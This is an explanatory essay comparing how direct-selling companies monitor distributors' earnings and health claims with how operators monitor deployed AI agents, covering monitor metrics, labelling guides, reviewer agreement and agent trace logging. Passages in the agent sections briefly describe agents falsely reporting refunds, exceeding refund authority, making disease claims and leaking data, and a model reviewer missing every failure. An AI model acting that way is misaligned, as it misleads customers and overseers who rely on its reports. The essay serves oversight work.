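# What monitoring distributors' social media claims can teach about monitoring deployed AI agents

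## The two monitoring problems

Direct selling companies sell through independent people, called distributors or sellers, instead of through shops. Distributors buy the company's products at a discount and resell them. In multi-level marketing, a common form of direct selling, they can also recruit others and earn a commission on what those recruits sell. Much of this business now runs through social media, where sellers write their own posts. Some of those posts contain prohibited claims, which are statements that the law or company policy forbids sellers to make on the company's behalf. Examples include a promise of a full-time income and a claim that a supplement treats diabetes.

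Direct selling companies and the bodies that oversee them look for these claims in far more material than their staff could read. Companies that deploy AI agents have a similar job. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as email, databases or code, and its operator has to find the few bad messages and actions among many good ones. Direct selling companies have done this kind of monitoring for longer, and agent operators can avoid repeating their mistakes.

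### Why a company cares what its sellers post

Herbalife, a nutrition company based in Los Angeles, illustrates the scale. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report to US investors, lists about 6.4 million members across 95 markets. Many of them only buy for their own households. In the markets where Herbalife counts distributors separately, 2.3 million members are distributors, who may resell products and build a sales team. The company had about 8,500 employees, including factory staff, or about 270 distributors per employee.

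Herbalife distributors keep the difference between the discounted price they pay and the retail price, and those who build a team also earn commissions and bonuses on the team's sales. A distributor can therefore make money from a post that makes a shake sound like a cure, or the business sound like a way to leave a day job. *Business Guidance Concerning Multi-Level Marketing*, by staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, describes this incentive, but only for illegal pyramid schemes, whose participants cannot recover their money without finding new recruits. Judging by how commissions work, lawful sellers probably feel a milder version of it.

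Greed is only part of the explanation, though. Bonnie Patten, who heads the watchdog group Truth in Advertising, says in *The Seal Has Been Broken* (Roush, 2018) that she often hears from distributors "who simply don't understand the law". Others learn their pitch from the person who recruited them and repeat it in good faith.

The company profits from the extra sales too, but it carries a risk that the individual seller mostly does not. The FTC can hold it liable for a seller's claim even if it told the seller not to make that claim. Former distributors bring class-action suits, which are expensive to defend. Bad publicity also falls on the brand. For example, in 2017 Truth in Advertising collected 3,000 examples of what it considered questionable income claims by members of the industry's trade association and their distributors, and wrote to each company about them.

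### Who watches the sellers

The company monitors distributors first because it can enforce its contract with them. Its compliance department searches for claims, contacts the distributors who made them and disciplines those who refuse to cooperate. Herbalife lists warnings, fines, suspensions and terminations among its sanctions.

It can also pay a monitoring vendor to do the searching. Jonathan Gilliam founded one such vendor, Momentum Factor, and also runs a monitoring business called FieldWatch. Gilliam (2025) writes in *Brand-Free 'Silent Claims' Are Triggering Regulatory Action* that most of these tools scan posts for the brand name, product lines, trademarks and related hashtags. FieldWatch was also building AI agents to watch sellers, so at least one monitoring vendor is becoming an agent operator itself.

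In the United States the industry also pays for a self-regulator, the Direct Selling Self-Regulatory Council (DSSRC). The council dates from 2019, and the trade association funds it but does not control its decisions, according to its parent organisation's page, BBB National Programs' *Direct Selling Self-Regulatory Council (DSSRC)*. Any company, consumer or non-governmental organisation may submit a complaint, but all 46 inquiries that the council opened in 2025 came from its own monitoring, according to BBB National Programs' *2025 Activity Report* (2026). The council uses two outside firms for this monitoring, which covered roughly half a million web addresses. Of the 46 inquiries, 35 concerned companies outside the trade association. About 94% of the claims at issue came from social media and video platforms. The council can close a matter without a formal review if the company agrees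 within 15 business days to drop or substantially revise its claims. The council referred five matters to the government that year, and every other company under inquiry took part in the process.

The FTC and the state attorneys general are the government regulators at the end of that line. The FTC can act against any company that breaks the law, and membership of a self-regulatory scheme is no defence.

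BBB National Programs' *Case #255-2026* (2026) describes a case that involved most of these parties and closed in February 2026. In routine monitoring, DSSRC found 16 posts by Herbalife sellers, most of them offering "financial freedom". Herbalife opened a file on each post and contacted the sellers, and 15 of the posts were removed or changed. The seller who wrote the last post never replied, so Herbalife suspended the account and asked Facebook to remove the post.

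Herbalife's explanation of why its own searches had missed the posts is the more useful part of the record. It had paused some keyword monitoring in September and October 2025 because its compliance staff were busy watching claims about a new brand. Several of the posts date from those two months, but others date from February to April, before the pause, so the pause cannot be the full explanation. Herbalife also pointed to limits in Facebook's search function.

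### From hotel meetings to automated searches

Before social media, sellers made their pitches in person, so companies had to attend to hear them. *Addressing the Modern-Day Compliance Issues in Direct Sales* (Oswald, 2020), based on a conversation with a former chief international lawyer at Herbalife, describes how company lawyers commonly sent someone in disguise to hotel meetings to hear what the leaders were telling people. That person heard the whole pitch, including the answers to audience questions, but only at one meeting. Mary Kay Ash, founder of the cosmetics company Mary Kay, described the difficulty as having "just one Mary Kay and 20,000 Mary Kay spokespeople".

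When distributors began selling online, compliance staff had to search for their claims instead of listening for them. Gilliam, in an undated article for Direct Selling News, describes compliance departments that ran Google searches all day and still missed things, and estimates that a single case took up to a dozen hours to resolve. In a 2018 interview with Roush, industry lawyer Spencer Reese advised against hiring a lot of people to search the web by hand because it costs too much. In *Regulatory Compliance, Analytics & AI*, Poel (March 2026) describes sales forces in which hundreds of thousands of people might post every day, across many languages and time zones, and rules out manual review altogether for large companies.

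In Gilliam's automated version, software gathers online mentions of the company, scores each one and flags likely violations. Less serious cases get an immediate response, often one the company has approved in advance. The riskiest cases go straight to the compliance team. The system keeps a record of everything for regulators to inspect later.

Nearly everyone who describes this shift sells something that depends on it. Gilliam and Poel both work for Momentum Factor, and Oswald's employer sells an app for distributors. Their accounts of how hard manual searching is agree with Reese's, and the ratio of 270 distributors per employee is enough on its own to show the difficulty. They don't give enough evidence for their claims about how well the software works.

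### Agents, and who checks them

Now suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle its customer email. The agent opens a message, looks up the order, issues a refund and writes back. It might promise a refund that the policy rules out, describe a vitamin as a treatment for arthritis, or send one customer's address to another. The company is responsible for all of these mistakes, but the agent has thousands of conversations a day, and nobody will read most of them.

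This use is ordinary. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026), a survey of 1,340 professionals from late 2025, 57% of respondents had agents in production, and customer service was the most common main use. Agents can also do more than before. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. They also cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

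Who catches such things depends on the team. The closest look at current practice comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, who interviewed 20 teams and ran a survey between April and November 2025, keeping the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. They asked how teams check their agents' output:

- 74% had people check it
- 52% used a language-model reviewer, a large language model that judges the output (engineers usually write "LLM-as-a-judge")
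- 42% used fixed rules

Respondents could choose several methods. Only 31 answered this question, so one response can change a figure by about three percentage points. Because the question also covered testing before release, the answers are only a rough guide to how teams monitor live agents.

Human checking was practical partly because teams kept tight control of their agents. In the same survey, 68% of agents ran for about ten steps at most before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. About half served the company's own employees, who can spot a mistake before it reaches a customer. In some firms the agent only proposed an action and an engineer approved it. Human checking gets harder to sustain as agents take on longer tasks and serve more customers, for the same reason that companies stopped sending people to hotel meetings.

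None of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on a language-model reviewer alone. Two of them had the model score its confidence in each response, then sent the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones to a human expert. Gilliam describes a similar triage for sellers, but without the random sample.

LangChain's larger survey gives similar proportions for human review (59.8%) and language-model reviewers (53.3%). Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some way to observe what their agents did, and most of those could inspect the full trace, the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in order. Only 44.8% ran evaluations on live output. LangChain sells tools for both jobs, so it has no obvious reason to understate either number. Many companies seem to keep records that nobody examines unless something goes wrong.

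### Four measures of a monitor

A monitor is the software, people or both that examine posts or traces for violations. Four numbers describe how well it performs. As a made-up example, suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are violations and the monitor flags 65 of the 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

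The base rate is the share of all items that are violations, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor flags, 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

People easily confuse the last two measures. This monitor wrongly flags only one in twenty harmless posts, but three out of four of its flags are mistaken because harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones. The Herbalife inquiry contained one mistaken flag of this kind. DSSRC had listed a post promoting Herbalife as second in its industry, with over $5 billion in revenue, but then accepted the company's argument that the post was not about what a seller earns.

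Recall is the hardest of the four to measure, because people have to review the items that the monitor passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares human reviewers with the language-model reviewer built into an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. In one batch of conversations, the humans identified nine recurring problems, and the built-in reviewer had caught two of them. In another batch, of 100 rounds, the built-in reviewer flagged no failures, while the humans confirmed 23 separate defects. An operator who looked only at the flags would have concluded that the agent was working perfectly. Reviewing a random sample, as Pan and colleagues saw at two companies, takes less work and guards against the same error.

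### How far the likeness goes

A direct selling company and an agent operator are both responsible for many actors whose exact words they do not choose. Each sets rules and supplies material, but the seller or the agent decides what to write to a particular person. Both oversee more output than people can read, and serious violations are probably a small part of it. Their rarity is the least certain of these similarities, and it may not extend to ordinary mistakes, since defects turned up fairly often in the ordering agent's conversations.

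Distributors are only an analogy for agents, so nothing measured on them is direct evidence about agents. Srikumar and Nguyen instead draw a comparison with cybersecurity, where companies that could not store all their network traffic learned to sample it and to watch the riskiest systems most closely. That comparison suits the problem of volume well. Sellers are the better comparison when the violation lies in the wording and careful readers can disagree about whether there is one, as DSSRC and Herbalife at first did about the revenue post.

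The two jobs also differ in ways that may limit what carries over:

- A company can record everything its agent does, but it sees only those of a seller's posts that it can find.
- It can change or switch off an agent directly, whereas it has to persuade or discipline a seller.
- Sellers earn money from strong claims and agents do not, although training may have rewarded an agent for something other than following the rules.
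- Copies of one agent share the same model and can all make the same mistake at once.
- A post stays up until somebody removes it, while an agent's payment or deletion may take effect before anyone looks.
- Regulators and watchdog groups can search public posts for themselves, but an agent's traces sit on private servers.

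## Writing rules that a reviewer can apply

Two reviewers can apply the rule "do not mislead anyone about income" to the same post in good faith and reach opposite answers. They need a labelling guide that defines the violation, gives examples of what does and doesn't count, and settles likely disputes in advance. The direct selling industry needs such guides because the law on earnings claims is broad. An earnings claim is any statement or image that suggests what people can earn by joining the business. US law forbids earnings claims that are false, misleading or unsubstantiated if they matter to the people who see them.

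### Five ways to promise an income

Staff at the FTC explain this ban in Questions 13 to 20 of their guidance on multi-level marketing. Their answers cover at least five kinds of claim, shown here with invented or simplified examples:

| Kind of claim | Example | What a reader gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Express | "You'll make $2,000 a month" | The stated amount |
| Implied | "Fire your boss" | Enough income to replace a wage |
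| Lifestyle image | A photo of a new car, with thanks to the business | The business paid for the car |
| Hypothetical | "Sign up 30 sellers at $1,000 of sales each and collect $1,500 a month" | Signing up 30 sellers is realistic |
| Atypical testimonial | "I earned $90,000 last year," from one of the few who did | Other sellers can expect the same |

These kinds of earnings claim overlap. The car photo, for instance, is also an implied claim and may be a testimonial. The overlap is harmless because reviewers only have to recognise that a post makes some kind of earnings claim. The list is mainly meant to stop them from approving a post just because it has no dollar figure.

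Modest claims are easier to miss than lavish ones. FTC staff's examples of claims that can mislead include sellers saying the business pays for their fuel, groceries or children's activities. They also include the claim that people who work hard will make money, unless the company has evidence of what hard-working sellers typically earn.

Reviewers can work out from the post how much a reader would expect to earn, but not whether the typical seller earns that much after expenses. The company should find that out before anyone starts labelling. If a company doesn't know what its sellers typically spend, FTC staff advise it to make no earnings claims, so it can simply write in its guide that every earnings claim is a violation.

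DSSRC's *Guidance on Earnings Claims for the Direct Selling Industry* (2020) comes closer to a labelling guide because it lists actual phrases. Sellers may not use "quit your job" or "be set for life" with a general audience, and they may not post pictures of mansions, private jets or yachts as the rewards of the business. DSSRC lists "financial freedom" and "full-time income" separately as high-risk phrases, which it judges in context.

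The lists change, however. In a case closed in December 2024, DSSRC described "full-time income" as prohibited and "financial freedom" as still only high-risk. Each label should therefore record which version of the guide the reviewer used. Otherwise, a difference between this year's violations and last year's may partly reflect the company's own edits to the guide.

### Why "results not typical" is not enough

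If a seller posts "$10,000 last month!" and adds "results not typical" underneath, FTC staff do not accept the disclaimer as sufficient, even though it is true. A reader learns that most sellers earn less than $10,000, but not whether they earn $8,000 or lose $200. At a minimum, staff want the typical seller's revenue and expenses displayed prominently right next to the claim. Even then, the disclosure is no defence if the net impression still misleads. The net impression is the overall message a reasonable reader takes from the words, images and disclaimers together.

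DSSRC adds some practical tests. Phone users are unlikely to see a disclosure if they have to tap "more" to reach it. If the platform leaves no room for a necessary disclosure, the seller should drop the claim. Some claims are so extraordinary that adding a statement of typical results cannot make them acceptable.

A reviewer can judge a disclaimer by first deciding what the post conveys without it, then asking whether the disclaimer would change the reader's mind. The same test can be used on replies from agents, which often end with a stock line such as "this is not medical advice". Applying it to agents is an inference, because the FTC staff were writing about advertising. But a general caveat leaves a specific false belief in place whether a person or a model wrote it, so a monitor that accepted the stock line as sufficient would approve almost any reply that included it.

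### A worked rule on disease claims

Take a company that sells supplements and uses an agent to answer customer email. FTC staff require "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for any health claim, and the company must have that evidence when it makes the claim. Someone who reviews emails cannot weigh clinical trials, so this company takes a simpler line and bans disease claims altogether. (US food and drug rules restrict such claims for supplements anyway.) The ban will catch a few statements that happen to be true, which is the price of a rule that people can apply. The company words it like this:

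> The agent must not state or imply that a product prevents, treats, cures or relieves a disease or its symptoms, or that it can replace a medicine. Judge each reply as the customer would understand it, given the whole conversation.

It then adds examples with labels and reasons:

| What the agent writes | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our turmeric capsules clear up arthritis." | Clear violation | It promises to cure a disease |
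| "Yes, it works really well for that," to a customer who asked about diabetes | Clear violation | The customer's question supplies the disease |
| "After a month you can stop your blood pressure tablets." | Clear violation | It offers the product in place of a medicine |
| "Each capsule contains 500 mg of turmeric extract." | Clear pass | It only describes the contents |
| "We can't recommend this for arthritis. Please ask your doctor." | Clear pass | It names a disease but makes no claim |
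| "It supports healthy joints," to a customer who asked what the product is for | Borderline, pass | Nobody has mentioned a disease |
| "It supports healthy joints," to a customer who has just described her arthritis | Borderline, violation | She would take it as a yes |
| "One customer wrote that it cured her eczema." | Borderline, violation | A testimonial may not carry a claim that the company may not make |
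| "I'm sorry about your psoriasis. Your order ships on Tuesday." | Borderline, pass | It expresses sympathy and makes no claim about the product |

Each borderline example needs a ruling, because without one a reviewer still won't know how to decide similar cases. When new borderline examples turn up, one named person should rule on them and add them to the guide.

The label for the sentence about healthy joints depends on what the customer wrote before it, so reviewers need to see the conversation as well as the reply. An agent's audience is often one person who has just described their specific health problem. DSSRC similarly considers the audience when it judges a claim. It reads a public post as a reasonable consumer would, and a claim made at an event for the top 1% of sellers as a reasonable member of that group would.

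AI developers write examples in much the same way. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), most of the Model Spec's examples pair a compliant answer with a violating one, often for a hard request near the boundary, and the company keeps the number of examples fairly small. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the violating answer lectures the user on ethics.

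The supplement company's guide should include a similar example, such as a reply where the agent refuses to give the serving size because the customer has mentioned arthritis. If every violation in the guide involves saying too much, reviewers won't flag an agent that says too little to be useful.

### From what an agent says to what it does

An agent can convey a disease claim without writing one. Suppose it gives the customer with arthritis no advice but adds a joint supplement to her next order as a recommended item. She would probably conclude that the supplement helps arthritis, just as she would if the agent had written that. If the company wants to forbid this, its rule has to mention recommendations and order changes as well as replies.

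Refunds need a different sort of rule. The net impression is of little help here, because the reviewer has to decide whether the agent had the authority to act and the facts to justify it. The company might write:

> The agent may refund an order if it has looked the order up, the order is no more than 30 days old, nobody has already refunded it, and the refund is no more than $100 and no more than the customer paid. It must pass every other refund request to a person.

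A second refund on the same order clearly violates the rule. A $40 refund on a week-old order clearly passes if the agent looked up the order and found no earlier refund. A request is harder to judge if the customer wrote on day 29 and got no reply until day 31. The company could settle that case by counting the days to the customer's first message.

Reviewers may also disagree about an agent that doesn't look up an order but issues a refund the customer is in fact owed. That should probably count as a violation, because the agent got the refund right only by luck. FTC staff apply the same principle to sellers, who need evidence for a claim when they make it.

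Changes to records work in a similar way. The agent may change a delivery address when the verified account holder asks, but not when the request comes from an unknown email address. A borderline case is correcting an obvious typing error in a postcode without being asked. The company might allow this if the agent tells the customer and keeps the old value.

A reviewer needs the trace for all of these, because an agent can write "I've refunded you" when it hasn't issued a refund.

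Rules about actions are easier to apply in one respect, because ordinary software can check dates, amounts and earlier refunds exactly. But the consequences of actions are harder to manage. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) notes that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse. The guide should therefore name the actions that need approval beforehand, because labelling a deletion correctly afterwards does not restore the file. OpenAI asks its models to favour reversible actions and keep them proportionate to the task. This is sensible advice for a model, but two reviewers could easily disagree about what is proportionate, so an operator has to turn it into amounts and named actions.

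### A developer's usage policy

A company that builds its agent on another firm's model also has to follow that firm's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, broadly bans creating or spreading false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues, but gives no test for what counts as misleading. It also contains a narrow definition of a medical recommendation.

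Anthropic's definition of a medical recommendation is much more like a labelling guide. It covers diagnosing a condition, recommending or changing a treatment or dose, and interpreting a person's symptoms. A qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI produced it. Anthropic also lists exemptions, including general information about a treatment and wellness content on subjects such as nutrition.

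When the supplement agent advises someone to stop taking blood pressure tablets, it is plainly making a medical recommendation. The claim "Turmeric capsules cure arthritis" is harder to classify. Because the agent has not applied it to anyone's circumstances, a reviewer could file it under general information, which needs no human review. But it is still misleading health information, which the broad ban covers. A reviewer who took "excluded from the review requirement" to mean "allowed" would pass the claims that the supplement company most wants to catch.

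Anthropic holds its customers responsible for what their agents do through tools, but leaves them to write their own refund rules. One provision worth borrowing lets an agent act without human review, where the law permits, on certain decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. A partial payment does not qualify. A retailer could let its agent grant full refunds but refer refusals and partial refunds to a human reviewer. This rule would protect customers but not the retailer's money, so the retailer would still want the $100 limit.

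Developers seem to improve these policies mostly by making them clearer. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, with new examples for the longer and more independent work that Anthropic's models now do. The company also moved its rules on fake accounts and similar deception from four sections into one.

### Testing a rule with two reviewers

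OpenAI has a good informal test of a rule. One reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the lines, apart from some judgement calls at the margins. The formal version is to give two reviewers the same items, keep them from conferring, and compare their labels. Here is an invented result for 100 posts:

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B clears | Total |
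|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Reviewer A clears | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 20 + 65 = 85 posts, or 85%. That figure flatters the guide, because two people who each clear most posts will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

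Reviewer A flags 28% of the posts and reviewer B flags 27%. If each flagged posts at random at those rates, both would flag 0.28 × 0.27 = 7.6% of posts and both would clear 0.72 × 0.73 = 52.6%, so chance agreement is about 60.1%. The observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or about 0.62. The reviewers therefore achieved roughly 62% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

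The correction matters most when violations are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 2% of posts at random would agree on about 96% of them, but their kappa would be around zero. A random sample of 100 posts is a poor test of a guide because it might contain only two violations. The test set should include many suspected violations and borderline cases. The resulting kappa will describe only that set and won't be comparable with the kappa from a different mix of posts.

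The disagreements are more useful than the score. In this example, the two reviewers flag almost the same number of posts, so neither is much stricter than the other, but they differ over which posts are violations. Someone should go through the 15 disputed posts with both of them. The guide may be fine if one reviewer overlooked a hashtag, but it needs a new ruling if both read the same words and drew different conclusions. The company should then test the revised guide on new posts, because the reviewers will remember the old ones.

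A language-model reviewer can replace one of the people. Two copies of the same model would be a weak check, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the rule itself is wrong

Two people can also agree because they are following the same mistaken guide. In autumn 2023 DSSRC published its *Guidance on Income Disclosure Statements for the Direct Selling Industry*. Many direct selling companies use these statements to report what their sellers earn. The guidance included sample wording that described the business as a chance to earn "modest or supplemental income". DSSRC also urged companies to give "some indication" of sellers' expenses, and accepted an estimate where a company could not provide precise costs.

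FTC staff objected to DSSRC's guidance in a letter dated 15 March 2024 from Lois Greisman, an associate director at the agency, according to GALA's *Not So Fast FTC Letter Rebukes Direct Selling Self Regulatory Council Guidance*. Greisman wrote that some of the guidance was not fully consistent with federal law or failed to address key concepts in it. Patten's *FTC Staff Urge MLMs Not to Rely on Industry Income Disclosure Guidance* quotes her advice that a company wishing to follow the FTC Act "should not rely on this Guidance".

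Greisman's main objection was that if expenses cancel out many sellers' income, even a claim of $25 a week is likely to deceive. Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Letter Says Self-Regulatory Guidance Inconsistent with Federal Law* quotes her as saying she knew of no court that had accepted an estimate as a reasonable basis for a claim.

DSSRC replied that it disagreed. The law firm Kelley Drye took a similar view in *FTC Staff Doubles Down on Rejected Koscot Standard for Pyramiding Claims*. The firm pointed out that staff letters bind neither the Commission nor the courts, and that sellers choose many of their own costs. It also saw no precedent for forbidding a claim about gross earnings that the seller clearly labels as gross.

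Those are fair points about the law, but the available figures support the FTC staff's view of "modest" income. Patten's watchdog group, Truth in Advertising, analysed 60 of the companies' own income disclosure statements. Among the companies that gave enough information, more than 80% of distributors made $1,000 or less in the year, before expenses.

Suppose a company had copied "modest or supplemental income" into its labelling guide as approved wording for sellers' posts. Its reviewers would pass every post that used the phrase, and kappa could be 1, but the company would be spreading a claim that FTC staff consider likely to mislead. A more accurate monitor would not help, because it would apply the same mistaken rule.

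Agent operators can make the same error. If a refund rule misstates customers' legal rights, the agent will refuse valid requests and the monitor will mark each refusal as correct. The mistake is more likely to show up in complaints than in the monitoring data, so complaints about items that passed review should go to whoever is responsible for the rule. Someone other than the rule's author should also check it against the law before reviewers use it. Where the law is in dispute, as it was here, a company can label by the stricter reading and mark the affected items so it can find and relabel them if a court later decides otherwise.

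## Collecting the content and tracing it to its source

Reviewers can't apply even a perfect rule to a post they never see. SeneGence, a cosmetics company, had its own compliance department and also paid an outside service to monitor its sellers. DSSRC still found six earnings claims by the company and its sellers, one of them from January 2021, according to BBB National Programs' *Case #207-2025* (2025). The case record doesn't show whether the service missed those posts or collected them and cleared them. A company in that position needs to know which happened, because it would fix the first problem by searching more widely and the second by improving its review.

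### From a platform to a named seller

Collection starts with a list of platforms to check. *What Platforms Are You Monitoring?*, which the monitoring vendor IntegriShield wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic, lists Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and TikTok, as well as eBay, Amazon and Mercari, where sellers may resell stock against company policy. It omits LinkedIn, where one of the six SeneGence claims appeared. A company can keep its list current by adding any platform where an outsider finds a claim.

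It then has to collect the posts. *Social Media Monitoring Tools*, from the NATO-accredited research centre NATO StratCom COE, lists three options: platforms' official interfaces for other software, commercial monitoring tools, and searching by hand with the platform's search box. All three depend to some degree on what the platform lets outsiders see, which is why Herbalife could partly blame Facebook's search function for the posts it missed.

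The usual search terms are the names of the company and its products, along with hashtags and common misspellings. Poel (2025), in *Beyond the Brand*, also recommends a watch list of known sellers' accounts, especially accounts with earlier violations. Poel's employer sells that service, but the reasoning is sound, because a watch list finds posts that a name search misses, including those that leave out the company's name on purpose. However, it covers only accounts the company already knows about, while a name search covers everyone on the platform.

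Saving the text of a post is often not enough, because the claim may be in an image or video. BBB National Programs' *Case #248-2026* (2026) lists a screenshot of earnings among the claims by sellers for Vivint, a home security company. Optical character recognition can extract the figures from a screenshot as text, and speech recognition can transcribe a video. Neither helps with a picture of bundles of money, like the one that accompanied a post in BBB National Programs' *Case #251-2026* (2026), an inquiry into the supplement company Bravenly, so the reviewer has to see the picture itself. The collector should also save a dated copy, because sellers edit their posts, as one seller did during the SeneGence inquiry.

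The company should next group duplicate posts and keep every copy. If 40 sellers share a team leader's graphic about earnings, a reviewer should judge the graphic only once, but the company still needs all 40 addresses because it has 40 sellers to contact. Software can find exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash. Cropping the picture changes the hash, so near copies need a similarity score. The company should also check the captions, since one seller may have added "$5,000 a month" to a harmless picture.

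The last step is to match each post to a seller. The company usually does this, because it holds the membership records. In BBB National Programs' *DSSRC Administrative Closure #248*, DSSRC found five posts on Facebook, Pinterest and Twitter. The company identified who had posted them and found that all five had left the business.

A link to a seller's personal shop page is strong evidence of who wrote a post, while a matching name and town are weak evidence. Asking sellers to register their accounts when they join would make matching easier. If a match is wrong, someone who did nothing gets a warning and the post stays up, so the record should include the evidence for the match. It should also include whether the person was a seller on the day of the post.

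### DSSRC's figures for 2025

The table below gives DSSRC's counts from several stages of this work, as published in BBB National Programs' *2025 Activity Report for the Direct Selling Self-Regulatory Council* (2026). The first two rows cover 1 January to 15 December 2025, and the others cover the whole year.

| What DSSRC counted | Number | One unit is |
|---|---|---|
| Unique web addresses found | About 526,400 | A page or post, with or without a claim |
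| Potential incidents reviewed | About 3,800 | A post, video or web page |
| Claims raised with companies | 608 | A statement or image |
| Inquiries opened | 46 | A case about one company |

The second figure is approximate because the activity report's counts add up to 3,826 by platform but 3,758 by subject.

Dividing one row by another does not give a base rate. For example, 3,800 out of 526,400 is 0.7%, but a potential incident is only a post that someone thought worth checking, and nobody has reported labelling the other 522,600 addresses. The addresses are also not a random sample of sellers' posts. DSSRC describes what it reviews as a "representative cross-section", but its two monitoring firms had to search for the material, and how they search affects what they find.

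Dividing 608 by 3,800 gives 16%, but this isn't the precision, because one post can contain several claims. DSSRC also picks the claims in its notices as examples and asks each company to look for similar ones, so a post it left out may still have been a violation. The false positive rate can't be calculated either, because nobody knows how many of the 526,400 addresses were harmless.

DSSRC's platform figures are better evidence of where it finds claims than of where sellers make them. Of the claims in its inquiries, 6% came from company websites and blogs, and the rest came from social media and video platforms. Facebook accounted for 2,644 of the potential incidents, or 69% of the count by platform. YouTube accounted for 293 and TikTok for 194, both down from the previous year. Facebook's share may be high because sellers prefer it or because written posts are easier to search than speech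 in a video, and the counts are not enough to separate the two explanations.

### Posts that outlast their sellers

Many of these claims are old. Peter Marinello, the DSSRC's vice president, told company lawyers in February 2025 that older posts still accounted for a significant share of compliance concerns about earnings claims. In an extreme case, described in BBB National Programs' *Case #246-2026* (2026), DSSRC contacted the cosmetics company Faberlic in November 2025 about nine claims, eight of which dated from August 2021 to April 2022.

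Sellers who posted old claims have often left the business. In BBB National Programs' *DSSRC Administrative Closure #252*, most of the claims dated from before 2018 and many of the sellers were no longer active. *DSSRC Administrative Closure #214*, a 2021 case, included a YouTube video that a former seller had posted in 2012. The company could not reach that person.

A collector that looks only for new posts will miss all of this. The company needs at least one search that goes back to its founding, and it should repeat the search when its rules change. A post that promises a "full-time income" may have passed under an older version of DSSRC's list. The company also needs to keep records of former sellers, or it won't be able to match their posts to them. It should store the date of each post separately from the date it found the post. Otherwise, a thorough search of old material will look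 like a sudden rise in violations.

### What searches cannot reach

FTC staff apply the same rules to live presentations and private conversations as to public posts. A search reaches only some of these:

- Private groups are closed to outsiders. IntegriShield reported during the pandemic that many sellers had found their way to private Facebook groups. A company can demand access, but only to groups it knows about.
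- Direct messages hide the pitch even when the invitation is public. One Bravenly seller claimed a full-time income and told interested readers to "run to my DM's". DSSRC could collect the post but not what the seller told the people who wrote in.
- Some posts disappear by design. An Instagram story normally lasts 24 hours, so a search that runs once a week would catch about one in seven.
- Live video leaves nothing to collect unless someone records it or the seller saves a replay.
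- An account under a nickname may not match anyone in the company's records.

A seller can also make a public post private. In the 2021 case with the old YouTube video, a different seller responded to DSSRC's concerns by setting two Facebook posts to "private". DSSRC wanted them deleted, because the seller could still show the same claims to a chosen audience. Any count of public violations would have made the change look like a success.

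The hidden claims are probably worse on average than the public ones, since a seller who knows the rules has a reason to hide the boldest promises, but nobody has the data to confirm this. Sending an observer, the old method for hotel meetings, still works for private groups and live video, although it samples only a little of what happens there.

### What an agent's trace can hold

An agent's operator can avoid most of these gaps by keeping full traces. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) shows how complete such a record can be. It describes TRACE, software for auditing agents in experiments, which logs:

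- the agent's standing instructions
- everything the model receives before each step
- every tool call
- every change to the agent's memory or to files in its workspace

The logging software is invisible to the agent. TRACE also records the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the same name can lead to different models. For a seller, the equivalent of these logs would be a copy of everything they read before writing a post.

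Most operators record less than this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes logs of a whole run from logs of each invocation, meaning each model call or tool use. For the supplement company's email agent, a log of the whole run might record that the agent handled a customer's message in 40 seconds and finished without an error. A log of each invocation would show that it looked up the order, found an earlier refund and then issued a second one. A reviewer needs the second kind of log to check whether the agent followed the company's refund rule.

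Some software doesn't provide that detail. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that today's agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a platform, Agentverse, where developers could see only the most recent log entries. They could not search older ones or follow a request from one step to the next.

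### When several systems share one task

A complete record of one agent may cover only part of a task. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that helps staff monitor computer systems. Each agent writes its own log, so following a request from start to finish requires joining the logs of all the agents that handled it.

The standard remedy is a linked trace. The first system to receive a request gives it an identification number. Each agent passes the number on when it hands over work, and every timed step, called a span, carries it. An engineer can then search for that number and see the whole sequence. This works only if every system passes the number on and records its steps in a compatible way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for these records, argues for a common format in *AI Agent Observability*. The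 five-agent system already builds on OpenTelemetry's software.

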